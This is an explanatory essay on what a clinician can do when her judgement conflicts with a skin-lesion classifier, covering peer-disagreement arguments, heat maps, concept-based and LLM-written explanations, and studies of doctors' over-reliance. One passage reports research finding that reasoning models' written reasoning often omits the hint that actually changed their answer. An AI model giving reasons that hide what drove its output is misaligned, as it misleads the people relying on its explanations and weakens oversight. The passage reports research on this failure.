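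For the clinician in the opening case, the rule means waking her superior. Pozzi and colleagues object that this could cause a dangerous delay in an emergency. The second physician might also disagree with both her and the AI, leaving three opinions to reconcile. Kempt and Nagel accept that their rule is meant for places with enough doctors. Where there are none, they think the need for care could outweigh the risk of relying on a machine.

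### What if both are wrong?

The rule treats agreement between doctor and AI as safe enough to act on. Jongsma and Sand (2022), in *Agree to disagree*, object that agreement needs justifying too. Two doctors may reach the same diagnosis for different reasons or by coincidence, but they can find this out by talking. If a classifier agrees with a doctor, she can't tell whether it responded to the same pigment pattern she did or to a ruler beside the mole.

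Pozzi and colleagues cite work by Rosenbacke and others on "false confirmation", in which a doctor and an AI agree but are both wrong. Their agreement can strengthen the doctor's mistaken belief and make her less likely to question the AI's output. Kelly raises a similar problem for the equal weight view. Suppose the evidence supports a probability of only 0.3, but one peer says 0.7 and the other 0.9. If they split the difference, they both settle on 0.8, and each takes the other's overconfidence as support.

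Under the rule of disagreement, none of the 30 melanomas that both the dermatologists and ADAE missed in the German study would have gone to a second physician.

Jongsma and Sand conclude that if disagreement between a physician and an AI calls for a second physician, agreement should too. Every patient would then need two physicians, and AI would slow diagnosis instead of speeding it up. Jongsma and Sand see this as a considerable reason to reject the rule that disagreement requires a second physician.

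Agreement between the clinician and the AI makes a mistake less likely, though it doesn't make the diagnosis certain. The German dermatologists misdiagnosed 48% of the lesions on which they disagreed with ADAE and 10% of those on which they agreed. A hospital that can't check every case therefore has good reason to check disagreements first. It could also check a random sample of agreements to estimate how often false confirmation happens.

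### Should anyone be the authority?

Pozzi and colleagues think all three proposals are attempts to find an epistemic authority, in a sense they take from the philosopher Arnon Keren. When an authority tells you something, you gain both evidence and what Keren calls a "preemptive reason for disregarding other relevant evidence". For example, a passenger who believes the pilot's announcement that the plane is safe to fly doesn't weigh it against an odd noise from the wing.

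If the classifier were an authority in this sense, the clinician would have to disregard what she saw and felt when she examined the patient. If she were the authority, she would have to disregard the classifier's answer. Pozzi and colleagues reject both options, because clinicians usually need to weigh AI output against other evidence, and a hospital that ignores the output gains nothing from having it.

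The philosopher Linda Zagzebski has a more demanding account of authority, which draws on intellectual virtues. On a view like hers, accuracy alone wouldn't make a classifier an authority. Ferrario, Facchini and Termine applied her account to AI systems in a 2024 paper whose title refers to their "presumed" epistemic superiority.

The German figures show what would happen if a hospital treated either side as the authority on which lesions to remove, and what would happen if it removed every lesion that either side called melanoma:

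| Whose answer decides | Melanomas left in place (of 653) | Other lesions removed (of 918) |
|---|---|---|
| Dermatologist only | 174 | 158 |
| ADAE only | 51 | 300 |
| Either one's warning is enough | 30 | 373 |

Operating when either the AI or the clinician suspects melanoma misses the fewest melanomas but leads to the most unnecessary operations. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how many extra operations are acceptable to catch one more melanoma, so a hospital can't decide just by asking whether the AI or the clinician is the better diagnostician.

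### Sorting disagreements by their source

Pozzi and colleagues think the right response depends on what caused the disagreement. They imagine a 75-year-old who arrives at an emergency department with sudden breathlessness, mild chest pain and a racing heart. A scan shows a small pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in an artery of the lung. Up to 30% of patients die if the condition is left untreated. The usual treatment is an anticoagulant, a drug that stops clots from growing but can cause serious bleeding.

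This patient has chronic kidney disease and has bled in the gut before. Clots this small may not always need treatment, and the guidelines leave room for the doctor's judgment. An imaginary AI system called PE-TER, which performs about as well as doctors, recommends a full dose of anticoagulant. Dr Parker, who is experienced, would rather give no drug and monitor the patient closely.

Dr Parker and PE-TER agree that there is a clot, but they may have different evidence about the patient. Dr Parker has seen that the patient is stable and heard about earlier bad experiences with anticoagulants, while PE-TER may have little more than the scan. They may also have the same evidence but weigh it differently, for instance if PE-TER treats the earlier bleeding as a minor risk. Or the disagreement may be about values, since both recommendations are cautious but PE-TER's guards against the clot and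 Dr Parker's against bleeding.

Each source of disagreement suggests a different next step. If PE-TER lacked a relevant fact, Dr Parker can take this into account when considering its advice. If they weigh the same risk differently, she can look for evidence of how similar patients have fared. If the question is which danger matters more, she should ask the patient.

Pozzi and colleagues suggest that Dr Parker might settle on a short course of anticoagulant, which would give PE-TER's advice some weight without following it completely. They think disagreements like this can improve decisions by making doctors more cautious and leading them to reconsider, so they advise against any standard protocol for handling all disagreements.

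Still, a compromise isn't necessarily safer than the alternatives. The short course carries some risk of bleeding and may not fully treat the clot, so it needs its own evidence. Sometimes no compromise is available, as when a doctor must choose between diagnoses of eczema and ringworm. Prescribing half the usual amount of steroid cream wouldn't solve the problem.

Pozzi and colleagues also suggest repeating tests, gathering more evidence or referring the patient to a specialist. These steps also take time, which was their objection to a second opinion in an emergency. Without a protocol, a tired doctor may do whatever is easiest.

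Their view is more useful to a clinician who must act today if she treats it as a set of questions. She can first ask what information the classifier received. If it received only a photograph, its result didn't take into account that the mole had been bleeding. She can then ask whether the conflict comes from a cautious cutoff, in which case her estimate of the odds may not differ from the classifier's. She should be able to find both answers in the manufacturer's documents.

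The clinician will find it harder to learn how the classifier weighed the evidence. Pozzi and colleagues acknowledge that the more kinds of information a system like PE-TER can use, the harder it is for the doctor to tell which ones mattered. If the clinician and the classifier both had a clear photograph, and neither missing facts nor the cutoff explains their disagreement, she still needs to know which features of the photograph led the classifier to disease y. Her superior can examine the patient and give reasons for his own diagnosis, but he can't tell her how the classifier reached its result.

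## What would an explanation have to show to settle the conflict?

Developers have several methods for explaining how a classifier reached its result. To see what the clinician would need from such an explanation, suppose disease x is an ordinary mole and disease y is melanoma. She is 0.8 confident that the lesion is a mole, and the classifier gives melanoma a score of 0.8. She had a clear view of the lesion, and the classifier received a clear image of it.

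The explanation has to be faithful, meaning it identifies what caused the classifier's output. If the classifier responded to ink but the explanation cites grey pigment, the clinician may find some grey pigment and trust the classifier for the wrong reason.

The explanation also has to show why the AI diagnosed melanoma rather than a mole. "Dark and asymmetrical" may describe the lesion accurately, but it also fits many moles. *Human-centered AI as a framework guiding the development of image-based diagnostic tools* (Allen, Yawson and colleagues, 2024) describes a project in which designers and physicians built a chest X-ray tool together. The physicians cared about the details of the AI's results only when these bore on a diagnosis they were already considering. *Healthcare AI, explainability, and the human-machine relationship* (2025) recommends contrastive explanations, which identify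 the features that most influenced a result and the values that would have changed it.

The clinician has to be able to check the explanation against the lesion. *Co-Defining Transparency for Clinical AI* (Bjelogrlic, Espinhal Amaro and colleagues, 2026) cites research finding that explanations reduce over-reliance when checking an answer with them takes less effort than accepting it blindly. If the explanation points to a grey patch at the lower edge, she can look for it with a dermatoscope in a few seconds, but she has no similar way to check a list of network weights.

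She also needs to learn whether the classifier used evidence that she lacked or missed. In the earlier arithmetic, the same two confidence figures could support an 80%, 50% or 20% chance of x, depending on how much evidence she and the classifier shared. She has little reason to change her judgment if the explanation lists only features she has already weighed, but she should look again if it lists white lines that she overlooked.

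Finally, the explanation has to look different when the classifier is wrong. Suppose a convincing explanation comes with 90% of the classifier's correct answers and 90% of its wrong ones. Seeing one then doesn't change the odds that the classifier is right. If only 30% of the wrong answers came with one, seeing it would triple those odds, so even odds would become 3 to 1.

### Heat maps

The most familiar explanation is a saliency map, which colours the parts of the photograph that most influenced the output. Developers often make one with Grad-CAM, a method that Selvaraju and colleagues published in 2017.

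Grad-CAM works on one of the network's last layers, where the photograph has become a stack of small grids. Each grid records how strongly one learned pattern is present in each part of the image. The program calculates how much the raw melanoma score would change if each cell of a grid increased slightly, and averages the results to get a weight for that pattern. It then adds up the grids:

heat in a cell = sum over all patterns of (pattern's weight × its strength in that cell), with negative totals set to zero

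Suppose there are only two patterns and four cells. For melanoma, pattern A has a weight of 2 and pattern B a weight of −1. For a mole, the weights are 1.5 and −0.5.

| | Top left | Top right | Bottom left | Bottom right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strength of pattern A | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Strength of pattern B | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Heat for melanoma | 1.6 | 0 | 0.3 | 0 |
| Heat for a mole | 1.25 | 0 | 0.25 | 0 |

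If the software scales the colours so that the hottest cell is always bright red, the maps for melanoma and for a mole look almost identical. The clinician could take the first as support for melanoma, but the second would support a mole equally well. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) gives a real example, in which a network's maps for "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute" highlight essentially the same parts of a photograph of a dog. Rudin complains that researchers tend to publish only the map for the correct answer, which hides the problem.

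Pattern B was strong in the top right cell and counted against melanoma, but the cell is blank in both maps because the formula discards negative totals. For a clinician who thinks the lesion is a mole, that cell is probably the most interesting part of the picture. Developers can get closer to a contrast between the two diagnoses by running the calculation on the melanoma score minus the mole score, though the result still shows only a location.

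The location a heat map gives is also imprecise. The Decoder reported on a benchmark in which heat maps of 14 × 14 cells were stretched over medical images of about 2000 × 2000 pixels, so each cell covered roughly 20,000 pixels. The maps did worse than human clinicians, according to Harvard Medical School's *Approach to Demystify Black Box AI Not Ready for Prime Time*. The researchers suspected that the coarse cells were one reason. The poor result could mean that a map misrepresents what the network used, or that it correctly shows that the network used the wrong part of the image.

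Even a sharp and accurate map would not show why the highlighted region mattered. Chanda, Hauser and colleagues (2024), in *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, call this the interpretability gap. If the map highlights the lower left of the lesion, a dermatologist might find a sign of melanoma there and assume that the network used it. But the network might have responded to a hair or a reflection in the same place. Because people tend to notice what confirms their expectations, she can easily fill the gap without realising it.

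A heat map is most useful to her when it highlights something outside the lesion, such as a ruler. This is a good reason to be suspicious, although the background is sometimes a valid clue, as in the earlier example of sun-damaged skin.

### Testing whether an explanation is faithful

Chanda's group tested the faithfulness of heat maps by replacing the pixels a map marked as important with random ones, running the classifier again, and measuring how far its score moved. If replacing the marked region cuts the melanoma score from 0.80 to 0.30, and replacing an equally large region elsewhere only cuts it to 0.78, the map has found something that matters to the classifier. However, the score may move only because a photograph with a scrambled patch is unlike anything in the training data.

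Another test replaces the network's trained weights with random ones. This removes what the network learned in training, so a faithful map should change completely. When Adebayo and colleagues tried this in 2018, some popular methods still produced much the same map, mostly by tracing edges in the image, but Grad-CAM passed the test.

Researchers can also alter the input slightly and check whether the explanation stays the same. *Artificial intelligence in pediatric arrhythmias*, a 2026 review, warns that a little noise in a heart recording can change a heat map drastically without changing the prediction. A dermatologist who took two nearly identical photographs and got two different explanations would have no way to choose between them.

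Comparing an explanation with what experts would mark tests whether it is plausible, not whether it is faithful to how the network reached its diagnosis. If a network relies on ink, a faithful explanation *should* differ from what the experts would mark. *Artificial intelligence-assisted endoscopic diagnosis of esophageal squamous cell carcinoma*, another 2026 review, recommends comparison with experts alongside stability tests, but cautions that heat maps can be persuasive without being faithful.

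### Similar cases and altered images

A retrieval system shows the clinician past cases instead of a heat map. The network converts each photograph into a long list of numbers and treats photographs with similar lists as alike. The system finds the stored photographs whose lists are closest to the new photograph's and displays them with their confirmed diagnoses.

Suppose the five nearest cases are four melanomas and a mole. The clinician can compare them with her patient's lesion, and if she also asks for the nearest moles, she can contrast the two diagnoses. She may notice that all four melanomas are on the face while this lesion is on the back, or that all four pictures include a ruler. But she can't see which resemblance the AI used, so she again has to guess. The number of melanomas among the nearest cases also depends on how many the collection contains.

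Some networks compare a new case with earlier ones as part of making the diagnosis. *The Allure of Simplicity* (Grote, 2023) discusses one by Barnett and colleagues that reads mammograms with a case-based strategy modelled on how radiologists reason. In a network like this, the resemblance to earlier cases contributes to the score, so the explanation is not added afterwards.

Counterfactual images, the minimally altered photographs that DeGrave's group used in their audit, address the clinician's question more directly. If the version classified as a mole differs from the original only in lacking a bluish patch, she can re-examine the lesion and decide whether the patch is really there and whether it is worrying. If only the lighting differs, she has good reason to discount the classifier's output.

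The classifier has scored both images, so the change between them does reverse the result, but it is hard to tell what that change was. In Rahman's audit, the control for pigmentation also added bluish-white veil, and a clinician comparing two images by eye could easily attribute the reversal to the wrong feature. Several other small changes may also reverse the result, but she sees only the one the program happened to find.

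### A classifier that has to name its features

Concept-based explanations use terms dermatologists already use. In one version, researchers take an ordinary trained network, collect images with and without a feature such as a blue-white veil, and find the direction in the network's internal numbers that best separates the two sets. If moving a case in that direction raises the melanoma score, the network is sensitive to something associated with the veil. Chanda and colleagues point out that the early uses of this method in dermatology described what a network had learned across a whole dataset, which helps with quality control but not with an individual patient.

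Their own system names features for each lesion. They asked 14 board-certified dermatologists to annotate all 3,611 biopsy-verified images of melanomas and nevi from a public collection. The images showed 1,981 lesions. The dermatologists already knew each diagnosis and explained it by choosing features from a fixed list and outlining where each one appeared. One of them annotated every image, and at least two annotated each lesion.

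The list has ten signs of melanoma, including thick branched lines, grey patterns, black dots or globules at the periphery, white lines, and an off-centre area without structure. Some signs, such as parallel lines on the skin ridges of the palms and soles, apply only to certain sites. The list also has eight entries for nevi, such as a single pattern in a single colour.

The network predicts only which of the listed features are present. A simple rule then gives a diagnosis of melanoma if the network detected at least two melanoma features. Chanda and colleagues chose two because it gave the best balance between sensitivity and specificity, and because it resembles a checklist that dermatologists already use.

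They also trained the network to find each feature in the right place. Its training penalty has two parts:

total penalty = 1 × penalty for wrong features + 10 × penalty for wrong locations

The location penalty is 1 minus the overlap between the network's Grad-CAM map for a feature and the dermatologists' outline, where overlap is twice the shared area divided by the sum of the two areas. If the map covers 100 units, the outline covers 60 and they share 40, the overlap is 80 ÷ 160, or 0.5. If a feature is absent, the ideal map is blank.

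The clinician would see each detected feature outlined and named. The display distinguishes strong evidence (calibrated confidence above 0.7) from weaker evidence. The consulting dermatologists preferred outlines because a coloured heat map hid the lesion.

This is a big improvement for the mole-or-melanoma dispute. Suppose the system reports grey patterns at the lower edge and black dots on the right. If the clinician had overlooked the grey patterns, she has learned something. If she looks at the black dots and sees only a hair, the system's own rule no longer supports melanoma, because only one feature is left. She can work out what would have to be wrong for the answer to change.

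The system was also about as accurate as the same type of network trained on diagnoses alone, with a balanced accuracy of 81% compared with 80%. But the test used only about 200 lesions, and the confidence intervals extend more than five points either way, so a modest loss or gain in accuracy could have gone undetected.

The explanation is faithful only for the last step, from features to diagnosis. A neural network still determines whether a grey pattern is present, by a process nobody can follow, and a shadow might influence the result. The annotators also knew the diagnosis, so they may have searched harder for melanoma features in lesions they knew to be melanomas. A network trained on their labels could learn to recognise melanoma as a whole and then output the features that usually go with it.

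One entry on the list, "melanoma simulator", suggests that this worry is realistic. It means a nevus that imitates melanoma. One annotator chose it for most of the nevi, and it became the system's most common explanation for calling a lesion a nevus. A clinician can't check that explanation on the skin, because it amounts to "this looks like melanoma but isn't".

Chanda and colleagues report that the average heat in their network's maps was 35.9 times higher inside the lesion than outside, compared with 4.1 times for the ordinary network. They take this as evidence that their network relied less on things like rulers. But its training rewarded maps that matched the dermatologists' outlines, so some of this difference would have appeared even if its use of evidence had changed less. The hiding test is stronger evidence, and they conclude from it that the system's explanations stayed faithful.

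A mismatch between the clinician's features and the system's is also hard to interpret. On a scale from 0 to 1, the features two clinicians chose for the same image overlapped by only 0.28 on average, and the overlap between clinicians and the system was 0.27. A clinician who disagrees with the system about which features are present might well have disagreed just as much with a colleague.

The fixed list also limits what she can learn from the system. It can point out a familiar sign she missed, but it can't identify a sign that dermatologists haven't discovered. Chanda and colleagues accept this limitation because doctors can verify familiar features.

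### Reasons in words

Newer systems write a report in ordinary sentences. In *Explainable Melanoma Diagnosis with Contrastive Learning and LLM-based Report Generation*, Zheng, Xu and colleagues (2025) built one that was 92.79% accurate on public images. Three dermatologists rated its interpretability 4.60 out of 5 on average.

The report comes from several separate systems. One network classifies the photograph. Other software outlines the lesion and measures its asymmetry, the curvature of its border and the variation in its colours. Another model, which matches images with text, picks descriptions such as "blue-gray areas". A language model, DeepSeek, then turns the measurements and descriptions into prose.

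Zheng and colleagues trained the classifier's internal representation to line up with the three measurements, so the report has some connection to the diagnosis. But the language model has no access to the steps by which the classifier reached its answer. If ink had pushed the score towards melanoma, the report could still accurately describe an irregular border that had no bearing on the score. The dermatologists' ratings show that the reports made sense to them, but not whether the reports reflected how the classifier reached its diagnosis.

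Evidence from text-only models suggests that this problem remains when a vision-language model gives both the diagnosis and the reasons, because the reasons can leave out what influenced the diagnosis. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favoured a particular answer. When the hint changed a model's answer, they checked whether its written reasoning mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning did so in 25% of those cases and DeepSeek R1's in 39%.

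Both models are now old, and newer ones may disclose more of the reasoning behind their answers. But a model like Claude Mythos 5.2, which is better than its predecessors at solving problems without written reasoning, can also leave more of the important steps unwritten.

The same experiment would be easy to run in dermatology. A hospital could add a pen mark to photographs of moles, find the ones where the diagnosis changed, and count how often the model's written reasons mentioned the mark. Until someone has done this for the model she is using, the clinician should treat its reasons as she would a colleague's, as suggestions about where to look. If the reasons include white lines and she finds them, they are evidence of melanoma, whether or not they affected the model's answer. If she finds nothing, she still doesn't know what the 0.8 was based on.

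Here is how the methods compare on what she needs:

| Method | Faithful? | Why melanoma and not a mole? | Can she check it on the lesion? | Evidence she missed? | Different when the model is wrong? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heat map | For location only, and roughly | Only with a map of the difference | No, she gets a region and has to guess the feature | Possibly, if she ignored that region | Mainly when the heat falls on ink or a ruler |
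| Similar past cases | Partly | Yes, if she also sees the nearest moles | She can compare, but not tell which likeness counted | Sometimes | When the cases plainly don't resemble the lesion |
| Counterfactual image | Yes, though the change may be hard to identify | Yes | Usually | Yes, even unfamiliar signs | When the change is in lighting or ink |
| Chanda's feature system | For the step from features to diagnosis | Yes, through the two-feature rule | Yes, apart from "melanoma simulator" | Familiar signs only | When she can't find the named features |
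| Written reasons | Unreliable | Yes, but a model could argue for either | Usually | Sometimes | Unknown |

### The case against explanations

Rudin thinks doctors and courts should not rely on explained black boxes at all. An explanation of this kind is a second, simpler model that imitates the first. If the imitation were perfect, nobody would need the original. If the two models agree 90% of the time, the explanation is wrong about the original 10% of the time, and the user doesn't know when.

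She adds that an explanation can predict a model's outputs well while misdescribing how the model works. Her example is COMPAS, a commercial program that American courts use to predict reoffending. Journalists at ProPublica fitted a simple model to its scores, found that race helped predict them, and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. But race is correlated with age and criminal history, and COMPAS may have used only those.

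She proposes building models that people can understand from the start, and says it is a myth that such models have to be less accurate. In her own work on predicting failures in New York's electricity grid, the algorithms differed in accuracy by at most 1%, and understanding the models helped the team find errors in the data. An interpretable model would also help the clinician add information that isn't in the photograph. COMPAS, for example, ignores how serious the current crime is, so a judge has to allow for that separately and may not realise this is necessary.

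Part of this argument doesn't apply to every explanation. "Without the ink, the score falls to 0.30" can be completely true about one photograph, even though it leaves out almost everything else, because it doesn't imitate the whole model. Rudin also complains that explanations often omit too much to be useful. That complaint is harder to answer, and the heat maps support it.

Rudin's remedy is also harder to apply to photographs than to criminal records. Babic, Gerke and colleagues, in *Beware explanations from AI in health care* (2021), say that insisting on fully interpretable models would mean giving up deep learning. Grote doubts that a strong version of Rudin's proposal, which uses only simple models, is feasible in medicine, but he defends a moderate version that combines deep learning with interpretable parts. Chanda's system is an example of the moderate version, and its 81% lends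 some support to Rudin's claim about accuracy.

Babic and colleagues object to explanations for a different reason. They think explanations will give doctors "ersatz understanding", a false impression that they know why the model gave its answer, when the explanation is only a rationalisation produced afterwards. They would rather have regulators demand good clinical trials. Like Kempt and colleagues, they compare AI models with medicines, which doctors prescribe because they trust the approval process. They make an exception for decisions about fairness, such as who gets a scarce dialysis machine, where they would use an interpretable model even if it were less accurate.

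In *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence* (2021), Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam reach a similar conclusion about individual patients. They accept that explanations can help people study a model's general behaviour, but they think the user usually can't tell whether the explanation for a single case is sensible and ends up relying on intuition. They recommend testing the model thoroughly on data from inside and outside the institution that built it.

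In *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare*, Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2025) reply to both. They see no need to choose between testing and explaining, and note that trials are slow, expensive and often unrepresentative of ordinary practice. An explanation might expose an implausible model before anyone spends money on a trial. They also question the comparison with drugs, since hospitals let only trained specialists operate X-ray machines, partly so that someone understands how the machines can fail.

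Cinà and colleagues reply that the objection raised by Ghassemi and colleagues applies mainly to images. If a model that uses medical records singles out a patient's glucose level, a doctor knows what glucose means and can judge whether that makes sense. A pixel has no such meaning, and they admit that when a heat map highlights a kidney, nobody knows whether the model recognised a kidney or something else in the same place. This is a fair defence of explanations in general, but it concedes the objection to heat maps, the kind of explanation a dermatologist is most likely to get.

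A defender of explanations can still say that testing doesn't answer the clinician's question. The clinician may already know that the classifier is right in about half of its disagreements with dermatologists. A trial can give her only that average, and she wants to know whether the classifier is right in this particular disagreement.

When the critics wrote, nearly all explanations in dermatology came from methods applied after training. Chanda and colleagues cite a 2022 review of 29 studies on dermoscopic images, in which only two used models interpretable by design. More types of explanation are now available. Allen and colleagues found that 8 of the 26 papers in their 2024 review used explanations in dermatologists' own terms, although Grad-CAM was still the most common image technique. Systems that name features partly address the complaint about ersatz understanding, because a doctor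 can check whether a named feature is there, but fluent written reports may have made the problem worse.

### When both sides agree on the features

Even an explanation that meets every requirement can leave the clinician's estimate as far from the classifier's as before. For example, she may learn that the classifier's 0.8 for melanoma rests entirely on a grey pattern at the lower edge, when she had already seen that pattern and agrees that it is six times as common in melanomas as in moles.

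One possible reason is a difference in base rates. As in the earlier example, evidence that makes melanoma 80% likely in a collection where 40% of lesions are melanomas makes it only 20% likely in a clinic where 4% are. The classifier would then be 0.8 confident of melanoma and the clinician 0.8 confident of a mole, even though they agree about the feature and how much it matters. To settle the conflict, she needs to know which base rate fits her patient, and she won't find that in an explanation of the photograph.

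They could also differ about what the grey pattern means. She might think it is only twice as common in melanomas, because she has seen many harmless moles with grey areas after sunburn or scratching. The classifier's figure comes from its training images, which may include few such moles. Either could be right, and counting grey patterns in a large set of biopsied lesions like this one would show which.

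Combinations of features raise the same problem. Chanda's rule treats any two melanoma features as enough, but a dermatologist may consider one nearly decisive and another weak. Two features that usually appear together also provide less evidence than two that don't, just as two opinions provide less evidence when both are based on the same dark patch.

The hardest case is a faithful explanation that points to a feature dermatologists have never used, such as a fine texture in the skin beside the lesion. The clinician can confirm that the texture is there, but she would need results from other patients to learn whether it is a sign of melanoma.

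## Do explanations help doctors tell good advice from bad?

A doctor may misunderstand or ignore even a faithful explanation, or find it convincing when the AI's diagnosis is wrong. To test whether explanations help, researchers give doctors cases with known answers and compare the diagnoses they make with and without explanations.

### What the experiments need to measure

A doctor who disagrees with a classifier can give up a correct diagnosis for the classifier's wrong one (over-reliance), or keep a wrong diagnosis when the classifier is right (under-reliance). A useful explanation would lead her to accept more correct advice and less wrong advice.

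Explanations can raise a doctor's average accuracy without helping her tell good advice from bad. Suppose she disagrees with a classifier in 100 cases, and it is right in 80 of them while she is right in 20. Without explanations, she accepts half of its advice, whether right or wrong. She is then right 50 times, 40 by accepting good advice and 10 by rejecting bad advice. With explanations, she accepts 80% of its advice, again whether right or wrong, and is right 68 times (64 + 4).

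The same explanations would not improve the doctor's accuracy with a classifier like ADAE, which was right in about half of its disagreements with the German dermatologists. In 100 disagreements, she would be right 50 times without explanations (accepting right advice 25 times and rejecting wrong advice 25 times) and 50 times with them (accepting right advice 40 times and rejecting wrong advice 10 times). She could only improve by accepting right advice more often than wrong advice.

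Some experiments can't detect over-reliance. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* reports a benefit from explanations, but the researchers included only cases in which the advice was correct, so anything that made participants more likely to follow the advice would have looked like an improvement.

Higher trust isn't necessarily a benefit either. For *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026) asked 418 members of the British public to judge 15 predictions by a skin-lesion classifier. Each prediction came with a melanoma score, a reliability score and a saliency map. Participants' trust did not match the classifier's performance any better as they saw more cases. They also hardly distinguished between trusting a prediction and expecting it to be accurate. But they never learned the true diagnoses, so they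 had little chance to improve.

### How doctors respond to advice without explanations

The 2020 study by Tschandl and colleagues gives a baseline. Its main experiment had 302 participants from 41 countries, more than half of them board-certified dermatologists. They chose among seven diagnoses for photographs of pigmented lesions, first alone and then with help from a neural network. When they could see the network's probability for each diagnosis, their accuracy rose from 63.6% to 77.0%.

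Other kinds of help did not improve participants' accuracy. One was a single probability that the lesion was malignant, which is of limited use for choosing among seven diagnoses. Another was a set of similar past cases with known diagnoses, an explanation method described earlier. Participants spent an average of 16.5 seconds on these cases, compared with 4.6 seconds on the probabilities, and looked at fewer of the cases as the test went on. The similar cases were shown instead of the probabilities, so the experiment doesn't show whether having both would help.

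Tschandl's group then tested faulty advice on 155 participants. When the network was right, they swapped its probabilities so that a random wrong diagnosis ranked highest. The network's normal advice had raised participants' accuracy by a median of 9.5 percentage points, but the faulty advice lowered it by 6.3. Doctors at every level of experience did worse, including those with more than ten years of practice.

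Experts who disagreed with the network's first choice switched to it in 29.8% of cases when they were confident and 53.9% when they were not. Confident experts gained nothing on average from the network's help, while unsure experts gained about 13 points. Tschandl and colleagues suggest that experts should ignore the software when they are confident. This fits the German study, in which the most confident dermatologists did better than ADAE. But the sample included only 15 experts, and the researchers inferred confidence from how quickly people answered, so the clinician in the opening case can't assume that her stated 0.8 means the same thing.

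Participants also considered how much the network's output differed from their own diagnosis. They usually stuck to their diagnosis only if the network had ranked it second or third, and they switched more often when the network gave its first choice a much higher probability than theirs. This roughly follows the arithmetic for combining two opinions, but it works only if the probabilities are sound, and the swapped probabilities looked just as decisive as the real ones. Tschandl's group left open whether explanations could protect doctors from faulty advice.

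### Explanations in dermatologists' own terms

Chanda and colleagues tested their feature-naming system on 116 clinicians, nearly all of them dermatologists or trainees. Each clinician diagnosed the same set of lesions three times, at least two weeks apart: first alone, then with the system's diagnosis, and finally with its diagnosis and explanation.

| | Alone | With the diagnosis | With the diagnosis and explanation |
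|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians' balanced accuracy | 66.2% | 72.3% | 73.2% |
| Agreement with the system overall | – | 77.1% | 79.5% |
| Agreement with the system when it was wrong | – | 63.0% | 67.9% |

The AI's diagnosis alone clearly helped. Adding the explanation made no significant difference to accuracy. With it, 52 clinicians improved, 34 got worse and 30 stayed the same. But clinicians' confidence in their own diagnoses rose by about 12%, and their trust in the system rose by about 18%.

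The rise in agreement with wrong diagnoses was also not statistically significant. The true change could be anything from a fall of about 1 point to a rise of about 11. If the system was right on 81% of the images, as its balanced accuracy suggests, agreement with its correct diagnoses rose only from about 80% to 82%. So the explanations may have made clinicians more willing to agree without making them better at spotting mistakes.

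Some of the agreement with wrong diagnoses was not over-reliance, because the doctors would have made the same mistake alone. A melanoma that the system classifies as harmless may also look harmless to a dermatologist. To measure over-reliance, researchers need to look at cases in which the doctor was right before seeing the advice.

The trust ratings had little to do with how reliable the system was. On a scale from 1 to 10, clinicians rated their trust at 7.55 when they agreed with the diagnosis and 4.8 when they disagreed. When the system gave explanations, average trust was 6.95 if it reported strong evidence for at least one feature and 6.96 if it reported only weak evidence, so clinicians seem to have made little use of a warning that should have lowered their trust.

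When clinicians and the AI system both diagnosed melanoma, the clinicians trusted the system somewhat more if it named the same features they had chosen. Such overlap is a poor guide to whether the diagnosis is right, because two clinicians looking at the same image chose very different features.

### An improvement in the eye-tracking study

A later experiment did find that explanations improved accuracy. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues (2025) had 76 dermatologists diagnose 16 lesions each, first with a classifier's diagnosis and then, at least two weeks later, with explanations as well. Average balanced accuracy rose from 79.9% to 82.7%, a statistically significant gain. Accuracy rose for 34 dermatologists, fell for 20 and did not change for 22.

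The researchers suggest several reasons why this result differed from the earlier one. Their new classifier was more accurate and showed only its most confident explanation instead of everything it had detected. The dermatologists also had less to do because they didn't have to rate their confidence and trust for each lesion.

Cameras tracked where the dermatologists looked. With the diagnosis alone, their eyes settled on an average of 14.2 points when they agreed with the classifier and 19.6 when they disagreed. With explanations, the averages were 16.7 and 22.7. Dermatologists examined a case more closely when the classifier contradicted them, with or without an explanation. But looking longer doesn't always lead to a better decision, and an explanation also adds more to look at.

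Chanda and colleagues found no significant difference between the two phases when the classifier was wrong, so the 2.8-point gain is not evidence that explanations help doctors catch a classifier's mistakes. Doctors also disagreed with the classifier slightly less often, in 95 of the 753 eye-tracked cases, down from 109. Because the classifier was usually right, doctors' being more willing to follow it could explain at least part of the gain.

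The two experiments also differ on who benefits from explanations. In the first, clinicians who took part in scientific discussions about dermoscopy gained more from them, while those who rarely used a dermatoscope did worse with explanations than with the diagnosis alone. The eye-tracking study found no link between the benefit and years of experience. Both results could be correct, because a dermatologist can practice for many years without often using a dermatoscope.

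### Fixed order and too many melanomas

In both experiments, the explanations always came last, so practice could have made them seem more helpful than they were, and boredom less helpful. The eye-tracking researchers cite evidence that radiologists are bad at recognising scans they have seen before, which makes it less likely that the dermatologists remembered particular lesions. But the dermatologists could still have become better at the task itself. If half of them had started with explanations, the researchers could have separated the effect of the explanations from the effect of the order.

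Half of the lesions in both experiments were melanomas, a far higher share than in practice. This matters because explanations might make doctors quicker to suspect melanoma. If explanations raised sensitivity by 10 points and lowered specificity by 5, balanced accuracy would rise by 2.5 points, close to the gain in the eye-tracking study. But in a clinic that sees 1,000 lesions, 40 of them melanomas, doctors would catch 4 more melanomas and wrongly suspect 48 more harmless lesions. A hospital might accept that tradeoff, but it couldn't identify it from balanced accuracy alone.

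### Letting doctors correct the explanation

If a classifier reaches its diagnosis through named features, a doctor can correct a feature she thinks is wrong and see whether the diagnosis changes. Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2025) tested this in *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration*. Twelve clinicians with expertise in dermatology looked at ten photographs of melanomas and seborrhoeic keratoses, which are common harmless growths. The model was right about seven of the ten. The clinicians could move a slider for each feature, such as "plaque" or "scale", and the model immediately updated its diagnosis.

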